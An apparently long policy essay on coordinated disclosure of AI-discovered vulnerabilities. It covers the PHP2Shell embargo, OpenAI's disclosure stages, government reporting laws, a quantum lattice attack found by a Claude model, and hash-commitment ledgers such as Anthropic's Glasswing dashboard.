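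Website owners also reacted unusually quickly. Within about a week, the number of exposed machines that Wiz could see fell by roughly 67%, and the number of organisations with at least one fell by 48%. Fixing half usually takes about a month. Early notice may have helped by giving hosting companies time to prepare, and the publicity may have helped too. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that governments from the United States to Japan told companies to patch or consider taking their sites down, and that parts of Wikipedia went offline. Wiz's figures don't distinguish between servers that owners patched and servers they switched off.

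### Did defenders find it first?

According to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), OpenAI says that frontier AI found PHP2Shell before attackers did. The attempt Amazon recorded on October 17 appears to contradict this. It came four days before the patches and three days before the forum post, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

But Calif had found one of the flaws in August, so an attacker who first tried it in mid-October could still have been two months behind. The attacker may have learned of it from someone told before the public, or found it independently, as Wiz did. The request may also have come from a researcher testing the flaw, or may just have resembled an attack. Contradicting OpenAI would require finding an attack from before August.

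Nobody seems to have found a PHP2Shell attack from before August, but that is only weak evidence that there were none, since secret attacks like those Bilge and Dumitras studied can go unnoticed for months. Amazon and other companies that save old traffic could search it for such attacks. Finding none wouldn't rule out an attack on a single target, but it would be better evidence than anything public now.

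People also knew about part of the problem much earlier. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes researchers taking two weeks to turn a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers into working exploits. Wiz traces the mistakes back more than a decade, so the two years probably count from when someone noticed the bug. If the bug was reported publicly then, attackers could have read the report too.

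OpenAI is probably right that defenders were the first to build a complete exploit, but the claim should include "as far as anyone knows." The public can't check it, and claims like it help sell AI models to defenders.

Amazon could recognise the October 17 attempt because it already knew about the flaw, or because someone who knew had told it what to look for. That is a good reason to give early notice to companies that watch a lot of internet traffic, since they can then warn the maintainer that attackers may already know about the flaw. PHP still waited until October 21, so either nobody noticed the attempt at the time or the group thought that one attempt didn't justify an earlier release.

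### An incomplete repair

Tzadik and colleagues wrote on October 21 that the patch fixed the problem "at its core" and eliminated all variants. Two days later, a related flaw became public. In *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, Arghire (2026) expected the November 19 updates to fix this flaw, which would have left it public and unpatched for 27 days. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that those updates also addressed an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

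Bar (2026), who works at Wiz, warned in *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities* that the defences companies had set up in October didn't block all of the new attacks. One of the flaws, which the company depthfirst had reported, got around the October patches. Bar knew of no attacks on these flaws when the patches came out.

An embargo limits how many people can test a patch, and PHP2Shell's patch had problems despite two months of work by some of the world's best-equipped security teams. Others quickly found related flaws once the code was public. A project could invite three more outside teams to attack the patch before its release. If each team had a 1% chance of leaking, the three would add at most three percentage points to the total risk of a leak, which seems worth it for software on most of the world's websites.

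### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI used the PHP response to design a process for handling critical flaws in widely used software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes five stages.

| Stage | Who joins | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners | Confirm the flaw, write a fix, and have frontier models look for ways around it |
| 2 | Affected organisations | Adapt the fix to older versions, test other defences and write filters |
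| 3 | Governments | Prepare warnings and protect public systems |
| 4 | More distributors, hosting companies and operators | Get ready, once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled |
| 5 | Everyone | Install the patch, with guidance and continued help |

OpenAI decides who gets early access by asking whether an organisation's role is to protect others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should get the same treatment, and maintainers have the final say. Each participant should receive only what its job requires. One company might need a description of what an attack looks like in its network logs, while another might need a working exploit.

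The group should reconsider its timetable if someone leaks the flaw, attackers exploit it, a public code change reveals it, or slow repairs are putting users at greater risk.

Adding most organisations late fits the arithmetic, but companies join in stage 2 and governments in stage 3, when the fix may still be unfinished. If one of them leaks the flaw before then, the maintainer has no patch to release. Until a working patch exists, it would be safer to tell only those helping to build it and the few whose own defences take weeks to prepare.

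Giving maintainers the final say is sensible because they know the software and have to answer for the patch. But a few volunteers may struggle to refuse when a company like OpenAI wants to tell someone else about a flaw. In the PHP case, OpenAI found the flaw, supplied the model and brought in the White House, and it writes that it "led a coalition". Maintainers would have more control if every new recipient needed their written approval. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), written for the Linux company Red Hat, likewise argues that the speed of AI shouldn't override a process based on human trust.

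OpenAI has asked for advice on how long embargoes should last and how to weigh wide notice against the risk of a leak. Its own records would help answer both questions. After each case, it could publish how many organisations knew of the flaw, when each learned of it, and whether anyone leaked it. Twenty such cases would give a better estimate of *ℓ* than argument could.

### Who gets left out

The criteria favour large companies because telling more companies makes a leak more likely. Suppose one hosting company protects two million websites, and 200 small ones protect 10,000 each. If each company has an independent 1% chance of leaking, telling the 200 small ones protects as many websites as telling the large one, but the chance of at least one leak is 87% instead of 1%. Leaving the small companies out is reasonable but unfair to them, because their customers wait longer for protection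 and have a reason to move to a larger rival.

Labs can reduce this unfairness without telling more people about the flaw. When the patch comes out, companies with early notice could publish their filters for anyone to use. The maintainer could also do what the OpenSSL project does and announce the date of a critical update a few days ahead without describing what it fixes. According to InfoQ, operators spent October 21 working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update, and how to tell whether they had installed it. They could have done most of that the week before if they had known only the product and the date.

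Announcing the date lets small companies have staff ready that day, which leaves everybody better off. It does invite attackers to search the product, but a leak is fairly likely anyway once many people know the secret.

People who run old software may have no official fix to install. In Wiz's data, 8.3% of the vulnerable machines were running PHP 7.3 or earlier, for which none existed. Early notice helps these people mainly if a hosting or security company can block attacks for them. OpenAI asks how to handle such versions but hasn't yet proposed an answer.

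### Should a lab tell its customers first?

Schneier once complained that CERT's paying subscribers heard about flaws before other users did. An AI lab faces a stronger temptation to tell its customers first, because it sells models to many of the companies that want early notice. OpenAI's three criteria don't include payment, but a large customer will usually be easier to reach, and the lab will already know how well that customer keeps secrets.

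A lab may give a customer early notice only if it would have told a non-customer with the same number of users on the same day. Outsiders can check this only if the lab later publishes the dates it gave notice. Wiz and OpenAI have named some of the companies in the PHP circle but have not given dates.

Project Glasswing raised a related problem. Anthropic gave its partners early access to a model instead of details of a particular flaw, which amounts to early notice of every flaw the model can find. Partners such as Apple and Microsoft could search their own products before attackers had a comparable model, but their smaller competitors couldn't.

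Partners also use software that other people rely on. Suppose a partner found a missing length check in an open-source photo library. Until May 2026, when Anthropic let partners share their findings outside the program, the partner could have fixed its own copy without the library's maintainer or other users knowing about the flaw.

The change fixed a serious problem with the program, but it allows partners to share findings without requiring them to. A partner that has fixed its own copy of the software has little reason to spend time writing a report for others. Anthropic could make access conditional on reporting flaws in shared software within, say, seven days of confirming them. That would add some work for partners, but they are getting a valuable head start.

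### What the law requires

China and the European Union both require companies to tell the authorities about some flaws, but for quite different reasons.

| | China, since September 2021 | European Union, since September 2026 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Makers of network products | Makers of products with digital elements | No general duty on software makers |
| Which flaws | Flaws in their own products, attacked or not | Flaws that attackers are actively exploiting | Companies mostly share voluntarily |
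| How soon | Within 48 hours | A first warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72 | No general deadline |
| Who receives it | The industry ministry | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Usually CISA |
| Limits on publication | No details before a fix, with narrow exceptions, and no exploit tools | None of this kind | None of this kind |

China's 48-hour rule covers flaws that nobody else knows about, so the government regularly learns of them before a patch exists. China encourages independent researchers to report to the ministry but doesn't require it. The ban on sharing unpublished details abroad would make it hard for a Chinese lab to join an international group like the one for PHP.

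The government has also shown that it cares about the order in which people learn of a flaw. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of Java software, to the American foundation that maintained it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

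The EU's reporting duty comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, which also requires a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw, so a lab's private discovery doesn't trigger it. Two months of quiet work on PHP would not have created a duty by itself. A failed attempt like the one on October 17 probably wouldn't have either, but a successful attack on a European company would have required makers of affected products to report the flaw within 24 hours of learning about the attack.

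In the United States, OpenAI and its partners chose to tell the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA about PHP2Shell. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process doesn't cover cases like this because it deals with flaws the vendor doesn't know about. The agencies therefore didn't need to vote on whether to use the flaw during the embargo. They may well have had no interest in using it, but no public rule clearly prevented them.

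### Do governments use what companies tell them?

An agency that learns of a flaw early might use it for spying. Dozens of security experts signed a letter raising this objection when EU lawmakers were drafting the Cyber Resilience Act. They also warned that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract thieves, as the NSA's did.

The clearest known case is from China, where a researcher won a hacking contest in November 2018 with an exploit for the iPhone. Apple fixed the flaws in January 2019. According to a 2021 investigation by MIT Technology Review, someone used the same exploit against Uyghurs, a persecuted Muslim minority, before the fix. US officials concluded that Chinese intelligence was responsible. The contest predates the 48-hour rule, but the case shows that a state can use a flaw before the vendor has time to patch it.

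Evidence about the rule itself is more circumstantial. In 2022 Microsoft thought the rule had likely contributed to greater use of zero-days by Chinese government hackers. A 2023 Atlantic Council study found that the ministry shares the reports it receives with other bodies, including one belonging to China's main civilian intelligence service. The hackers could learn of the flaws this way, but neither finding links a particular report to a particular attack. Chinese hackers were also improving for other reasons.

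In 2025, attacks on SharePoint began on July 7, one day before the first patch and the same day Microsoft sent its last early notices to members of its early-warning program. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to Chinese state groups. It later stopped sending demonstration code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Nobody has publicly shown that a member leaked the flaw, which had already appeared at a hacking contest in May. But the new rule makes sense even if no member did, because a Chinese member might have to choose between breaking its agreement with Microsoft and breaking the law.

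The same worry applies to the United States. Bloomberg reported in 2013 that Microsoft told US intelligence agencies about flaws before releasing the fixes and didn't know how the agencies used the information. Meanwhile, the NSA had been keeping EternalBlue for itself. A lab that refuses to tell Beijing about an unpatched flaw but tells Washington two months early is trusting the US government's intentions, even though many of the users it hopes to protect live in other countries.

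Labs can lower the risk that a government will use a flaw by sharing fewer details and sharing them later. CISA needs the product, the affected versions, the severity and the patch date to prepare a public warning, but it doesn't need a working exploit. An agency told five days before the release has much less time to use the flaw than one told two months before, and most government departments need only a few days to get ready. A lab should also tell friendly governments on the same day, so that none of them knows weeks before the others.

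OpenAI has asked whether governments should be able to exploit a flaw to patch systems that they own or manage but can no longer access. An agency that does this needs the exploit, not just a warning, and it could use the same code on someone else's system. If governments are to have that power, the safest time to give them the exploit is after the patch is public, when the exploit is less useful for secret attacks and the machines that still need the patch are easier to identify.

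## Flaws that no patch can quickly fix

A disclosure deadline of 30 or 90 days makes sense only if somebody can write a fix in that time and users can install it. But if the flaw is in a computer chip, or in the mathematics behind an encryption method, the repair takes years. The finder must either keep the flaw secret that long or publish it while nearly everyone is still exposed.

| Where the flaw is | Why the repair takes years | What people can do meanwhile |
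|---|---|---|
| A computer chip | The maker can't change chips it has already sold | Install software that avoids the faulty feature, usually at some cost in speed |
| A protocol, the rules by which different products communicate | Every product has to change, and new versions must still work with old ones | Filter suspicious traffic |
| Industrial equipment | Machines run for decades, and updating one may mean stopping a factory | Disconnect it from the internet |
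| Abandoned software | Nobody maintains it | Replace it, or have a hosting company block attacks |
| An encryption method | Every program and device that relies on it has to switch | Use longer keys, or add a second method |

Secrecy helps least with abandoned software, because nobody is using the time to write a fix. Another year of silence about PHP2Shell wouldn't have produced an official patch for the oldest versions of PHP. It makes more sense to withhold the exploit but tell people who run such software to replace it.

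In the other cases, secrecy does give defenders more time, but a secret is hard to keep for years. If other people independently rediscover 6% of flaws each year, which is close to RAND's estimate, the chance that someone rediscovers a particular flaw within eight years is 39%. If they rediscover half of flaws each year, the chance is 99.6%.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and doing that work in advance. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws the result away, but the work leaves traces that another program can detect by measuring how quickly memory responds. In 2017 researchers found that attackers could use these traces to read passwords and other secrets from memory that should have been off limits. The flaws, called Spectre and Meltdown, affected most of the world's computers and phones.

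Jann Horn of Project Zero reported Spectre and Meltdown to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017. The team's 90-day deadline would have expired in August, months before the main operating systems had a workaround, so the team made an exception. Silvanovich names Spectre and Meltdown among the five cases in 12 years in which it has done so. The team makes an exception only when publication is likely to cause very widespread harm and delay would help prevent it. Project Zero records every exception publicly, so other vendors can see how unlikely they are to get one.

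The flaws stayed secret for 216 days, during which at least three other groups independently found one or both. Then outsiders noticed Linux developers adding an unusual workaround to public code and guessed that something serious was behind it. The companies published on January 3, 2018, six days earlier than planned. The US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws from the news.

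By then the big software companies had workarounds ready or nearly ready, although some early updates made computers restart unexpectedly and Intel had to ask customers to stop installing one. Chips with some built-in protection went on sale late in 2018, and people kept using the old ones for years. The embargo lasted roughly until a workaround could stop the worst attacks, which is a more realistic aim for hardware than waiting for a repair in the chips themselves. Nobody seems to have documented widespread attacks using either flaw, though such attacks leave little evidence.

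Vendors can't count on getting seven months. Silvanovich advises them to plan how they would protect users without a patch, since attackers may find the next flaw first.

### What Anthropic's model found

When a browser connects to a bank, the two agree on a secret key using a mathematical problem that is easy to set and extremely hard to solve. For decades most websites have used RSA or elliptic curves for this. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve the problems behind both. No such computer exists yet, but the US standards agency NIST has chosen replacements so that people can switch in time. The main replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, are ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

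ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points, here with hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy with a good description of the grid and seems hopeless with a bad one. Both schemes use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern keeps the keys small and the calculations fast, but an attacker might exploit that pattern too.

In 2026 an unreleased Claude model found a way for a quantum computer to do that. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the attack's running time as roughly

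*n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*),

where *n* is the size of each structured component of the lattice, *k* is the number of components, and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. For a fixed *k*, this grows far more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected. To see the difference, ignore the constants and compare 2^*n* with *n*^(log *n*), using logarithms to base 2. If *n* doubles from 256 to 512, the first rises from 2^256 to 2^512. The second rises only from 2^64 to 2^81, or about 131,000 times.

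But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and get stronger by increasing *k*, and the work the attack requires still rises steeply with *k*. The constants are also enormous. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly less work and are still far from practical.

The model found no better attack on the main lattice systems that runs on ordinary computers. It also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, a slower alternative that lacks the repeating pattern. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that three of Anthropic's four papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

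### Two weeks of private review

Anthropic gave drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government on November 16 and published them on November 30. Several of the cryptographers belonged to CIRG, which has 21 members from universities and industry.

News of the finding got out before the papers did. On November 27 the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that a breakthrough was coming that wouldn't endanger any system in use, but that he couldn't reveal more. The next day The Guardian reported that AI labs were holding discoveries that could upend the security of the internet. Someone then worked out the main paper's title from a digital fingerprint that a cryptocurrency executive had posted.

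Steven Galbraith, a mathematician at the University of Auckland, thought the result had been over-hyped and objected to headlines saying that Anthropic had "cracked" advanced encryption (Ilanko, 2026, *AI company finds weakness in future cybersecurity*). Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, called the rumours irresponsible and pointed out that people still use RSA 32 years after Shor's discovery, because nobody has built a quantum computer that can break it.

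When Anthropic did publish, it published nearly everything. The main paper is 283 pages long and contains the whole attack, and software released with the papers lets others verify the claims. Galbraith noted that Anthropic had not reported how long the research took or what the computing cost.

Publishing the attack was safe for the time being because nobody can run it, and useful because people are still choosing which post-quantum systems to adopt and how to set them up. CIRG advised them to choose the highest security level their application can support, combine methods that rely on different mathematics, and make each method easy to replace. It urged NIST to approve a wider range of alternatives, even slower ones. NIST had already picked one backup, HQC, that doesn't use lattices.

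CIRG also advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. This was the most important advice, because a company that read only the headlines might have postponed the switch and stayed with RSA, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) told operators already using the new standards to do nothing for now. A mistake made while hurriedly changing keys would put their data at greater risk than the attack does.

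On December 3 NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It told organisations to speed up the switch, starting with their most critical systems, and asked cryptographers to revisit their projections given what AI can now do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also said the research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography (Woollacott, 2026).

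CIRG asked AI labs to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic should do this, especially for its reassuring results. A failed search for an attack on unstructured lattices is much better evidence of their safety if it took months on thousands of chips than if it took an afternoon.

### The discoveries that stayed secret

On December 2, two days after the lattice papers came out, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies did not identify the systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch immediately. The Korea Herald's *US agency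 says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) reports that the NSA called the same discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption.

The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, clarified to journalists that the agencies had not meant Anthropic's papers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid, but wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He expected it to remain a national security matter, out of reach of criminals.

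Anthropic published every step of an attack that nobody can use, against systems people are moving to, while the US government published none of the steps of an attack that might be more practical and that targets systems already in use.

### What operators can do with a warning

Operators can act on the warning even without details. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators of sensitive systems to find and remove several encryption methods that it never approved for them, some of which are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. Systems that can't switch yet may use larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. The NSA doesn't say that anyone has broken the listed methods, and it had recommended keys of that size for years, so the guidance reveals little about the discoveries.

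Operators can't decide which systems to fix first without knowing what kind of computer the attack needs. If it needs a quantum computer, they should start with data that must stay secret for a long time, because an enemy can record it now and decrypt it later. Signatures can wait, since nobody can forge one until the computer exists. But if the attack runs on ordinary computers, someone might soon be able to sign a fake software update, so signatures become just as urgent. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until 2031 for signatures. Doing key agreement first makes sense for a quantum threat but could be wrong for an ordinary one.

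The agencies could help operators by revealing only whether the attack needs a quantum computer. Hostile governments would also learn where to look, but they already know that an attack on current cryptography exists, and they have their own models to search with. Operators probably need the answer more than hostile governments do, unless it would point to one particular attack.

Outsiders can't check the warning. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, offers three possible explanations. Someone may have found a new attack on a problem such as the one behind RSA, which would be fairly serious if the attack runs efficiently on ordinary computers. Someone may instead have found a quantum attack that needs a smaller machine, or a better way to correct a quantum computer's errors. Postlethwaite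 says no public information makes any of these more likely than the others.

The British statement is some confirmation, but the NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Several technology companies backed the advice to switch faster without publishing any evidence either. The NSA has a conflict of interest, since it could use the discoveries to read foreign messages while other countries are still switching. There is no public sign that it is doing so, and an agency that wanted to keep that advantage would have little reason to urge everyone to change their encryption. A lab or agency could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that it has an attack without revealing it.

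The lack of detail also had drawbacks. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. People who conclude that the agencies were exaggerating may take the next warning less seriously.

### Should labs publish mathematical attacks?

While patching a program protects it from then on, switching to a new encryption method protects only new messages, not those an adversary has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If a lab published a practical attack on the old method, anyone with such recordings could read them. This is the best reason for keeping the attack secret, and it still applies after everyone has switched.

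The main reason to publish is that people won't do years of expensive work without knowing why. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca helps show whether that work will finish in time. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the years until everyone has switched to a safe method, and *z* the years until someone can break the old one. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, the messages sent in the last *x* + *y* − *z* years before the switch become readable too soon.

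Suppose messages must stay secret for 10 years, the switch takes eight, and a practical attack is 15 years away. Three years of messages are then at risk. If publication shortens the switch to four years but brings the attack forward to year 12, only two years of messages are at risk. If it brings the attack forward to year nine, five years of messages are. Publication therefore helps only if it speeds up the switch by more than it speeds up the attack. (All these numbers are invented.)

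The 2026 cases support some of the assumptions in this debate better than others. They give good evidence that publication helps people judge an attack, since a vague warning can mislead even an expert. When Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of the main post-quantum methods were "not really 'post-quantum' at all", he knew little more than the paper's title. After the paper came out, he added an update, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, saying that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on *k*.

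An earlier case from 2026 supports the same conclusion. An Anthropic researcher working with Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as a standard. According to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company told HAWK's designers in June and published at the same time as a notice went to NIST's public mailing list. Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* reports that the designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after publication, although it had passed two rounds of expert review. Nobody had to replace anything, because HAWK wasn't in use yet. Still, the designers had weeks to check the attack before publication, and CIRG had two weeks with the lattice papers, so much of the checking can be done privately.

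There is less evidence that people need a reason before they switch. The December warning gave no technical reason, and large technology companies supported it within a day. It is too soon to know whether smaller organisations will move any faster. The lattice papers don't give anyone a reason to leave RSA sooner, and without CIRG's advice they might have led people to leave it later.

Published attacks tend to improve. CIRG expects this one to get better in the near future, though it doesn't know whether that will make real systems easier to break. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2026), a 2012 paper claimed strong security for one kind of structured lattice on the assumption that problems on the related "ideal lattices" were hard. By 2026, according to the blog, the damage to ideal lattices was so great that no expert would recommend relying on them. Browsers, Signal and iMessage already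 use ML-KEM, so if someone makes the new attack practical, messages recorded today could become readable.

But keeping the papers secret might not have delayed that by much. CIRG mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and build on a result from OpenAI. With more than one lab's work already producing attacks on the same kind of mathematics, Anthropic was right to publish while the attack was useless and people could still choose something else. That reasoning doesn't apply to an attack that someone could run today on recorded messages. A lab should keep the method of such an attack secret, but the people who have to replace the encryption need to know which kind is at risk.

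## Proving a discovery without revealing it

A lab that doesn't disclose the flaws its models find is asking people to take its word that they exist. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic reported finding many flaws but refused to release details and just said "trust us". A lab can reduce the need for trust with a hash commitment, which shows that it had written a particular report by a particular date. A zero-knowledge proof can go further and show that the flaw is real.

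### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns any file into a short code, called a hash or fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint, or to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

Suppose a lab has found the missing length check in the photo program.

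1. The lab writes its full report and saves it as a file.
2. It adds a long random value to the file.
3. It runs the file through the hash function and publishes the fingerprint.
4. Once users have had time to install the patch, it publishes the file, including the random value.
5. Anyone can run the file through the same function and compare the result with the fingerprint from months earlier.

If the two match, the lab had this exact text when it published the fingerprint and hasn't changed it since.

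The random value stops people from guessing the report. Suppose the file said only "photo program, caption reader, missing length check". An attacker could list 10,000 programs, 100 features and 50 kinds of flaw, which makes 50 million possible sentences. At a million fingerprints a second, a laptop could try them all in under a minute. Adding a 128-bit random value gives each sentence about 3 × 10^38 versions, which is far too many to try. Guessing is a real risk, since someone worked out the title of Anthropic's main lattice paper from a fingerprint before the paper came out.

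A full report is much harder to guess than a title, because the attacker would have to reproduce every word. Anthropic seems to rely on this, since its *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields that go into each fingerprint, and none of them is a separate random value. The fields do include an eight-character identifier, which would add over a trillion possibilities if Anthropic picks it at random. But Anthropic leaves a field blank if it doesn't yet have the information, and a report with many blanks is easier to guess. Anthropic could easily fix this by adding a proper random value to the fields.

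### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

A match doesn't show that the flaw is real, that it is serious, or that nobody else had reported it earlier. A lab could commit to its model's report of a nonexistent flaw, and the fingerprint would still match.

The date of a fingerprint also needs outside confirmation. The "date committed" in Anthropic's public list comes from the company's own records, and it can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the fingerprint or first listed it. Outsiders can therefore be sure only that a fingerprint existed by the day someone saved a copy of the page. Garrity noted in September that Anthropic had updated the list only twice, in bulk, so the "date committed" could be months earlier than the first saved copy. Sending each day's new fingerprints to an outside organisation such as CERT/CC would solve this.

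A finder can also cheat by committing to many reports and revealing only the correct ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 guesses and 50 are right. The finder publishes a fingerprint of each guess and later reveals only the 50 correct reports. All 50 match their fingerprints and describe real flaws, so the finder seems never to be wrong. The trick fails if all the fingerprints are on one permanent public list, because readers can see the other 950 that the finder withdrew or never revealed.

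### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic has kept such a list, which it calls a ledger, since May 2026. Each entry shows more as the flaw moves towards publication.

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The fingerprint and the commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project, the kind of flaw, and usually a page with the original text for checking |
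| If Anthropic withdraws the finding before revealing it | The fingerprint and the commitment date, marked as withdrawn |

Anthropic never removes a fingerprint, so it can't quietly drop a bad finding from the list. It also can't quietly change a severity rating, because the original text includes the ratings given at the time.

But readers can't tell why an entry was withdrawn. The finding may have been wrong, someone may already have known about the flaw, or Anthropic may only have edited the report, which produces a new fingerprint and a new entry. Anthropic could give the reason for each withdrawal without naming the project, which would also help measure rediscovery.

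The ledger also leaves out most of what the models find, as the figures for November 2, 2026 show.

| Anthropic's figures | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms checked |
| Valid | 6,009 | Those the firms judged real (94.2%) |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 after the firms' review, and 3,225 without it |
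| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have since released a fix |
| Ledger entries | 7,349 | Findings that Anthropic has reported or planned to report, including duplicates and withdrawals |

Anthropic had not yet reported 4,147 of the findings that the firms judged valid. The ledger has only 2,262 entries for anything besides reported flaws, so at least 1,885 valid findings seem to have no entry. Anthropic can therefore still choose which findings to commit to. It could remove doubts about selective commitment by committing to every candidate on the day a model finds it. The fingerprints of all 37,966 candidates would fit in about five megabytes.

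The 94.2% validity rate covers only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritises the ones that look most serious. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) asks how the rate could rise from 90.8% while the number of duplicates grew. It could because duplicates of known flaws count as valid, as do findings the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

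Unreviewed findings can be much less reliable. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and, according to VulnCheck, he was still assessing the other nine. People have searched curl far more thoroughly than most programs, so these results are probably worse than average, but they are a good reason not to assume that 94% of the other 31,590 candidates are real.

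### Did maintainers fix 217 flaws or 629?

Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched flaws in the November 2 update, but VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes from the same update. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two numbers and explains that 217 of the 629 flaws have the status "fixed" in the ledger.

The other 412 were probably patched but not yet revealed. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once a fix comes out after the report, but the ledger seems to mark a flaw "fixed" only when Anthropic reveals it. The ledger hides a project's name until the reveal, and in September Garrity could count the projects behind all 202 entries then marked "fixed", so all of those flaws had apparently been revealed.

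VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes in two months is based on the number of patched flaws Anthropic revealed. Over the same period, the number of patched flaws on the dashboard rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

Even with this explanation, Anthropic was probably late in publishing its reports. In early September, 219 flaws were patched but unrevealed. Anthropic's policy at the time was to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, so nearly all of these should have been public by late October. Some may have been duplicates, and the policy allows longer waits in difficult cases, but only 15 were added. The delay matters because outsiders can't check a fingerprint until the lab publishes the report behind it.

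VulnCheck also compares its 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6%. The candidates include flaws that maintainers can't be expected to fix because nobody has reported them. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, which is still low.

The two also disagree about duplicates. VulnCheck's table shows them rising from two to 1,670 in two months (its text and the ledger both give 1,654), and VulnCheck takes the rise as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. But Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of its own findings. If outsiders already knew about the flaw, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) adds that the two earlier entries had a different label, "merged", so the categories aren't directly comparable.

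The duplicate reports suggest that Anthropic wasted maintainers' time. By October 8 it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk, according to EconoTimes. On November 2 the dashboard listed 3,225 reports sent without outside review. Anthropic says it lowered this and other totals after finding that many reports were duplicates. Adding the 1,654 duplicates back gives 4,879, so about a third of the unreviewed reports may have been duplicates.

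Anthropic has answered at least one earlier criticism. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity found it odd that the list left out the one FreeBSD flaw the company had identified when it announced Project Glasswing. The dashboard now includes it.

VulnCheck searched public records and found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic. This count provides a check that fingerprints can't, because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's account of how many flaws it has found. But a CVE doesn't guarantee that a flaw is serious. Attackers had exploited two of the 442.

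### Naming the product within a week

Google Project Zero's list works almost the opposite way. On October 30, 2026, the team reported a flaw in what its list calls Apple's "Image Frameworks". By November 3, it had published the vendor, the product, the report date and the January 28, 2027 deadline, but no severity rating or fingerprint.

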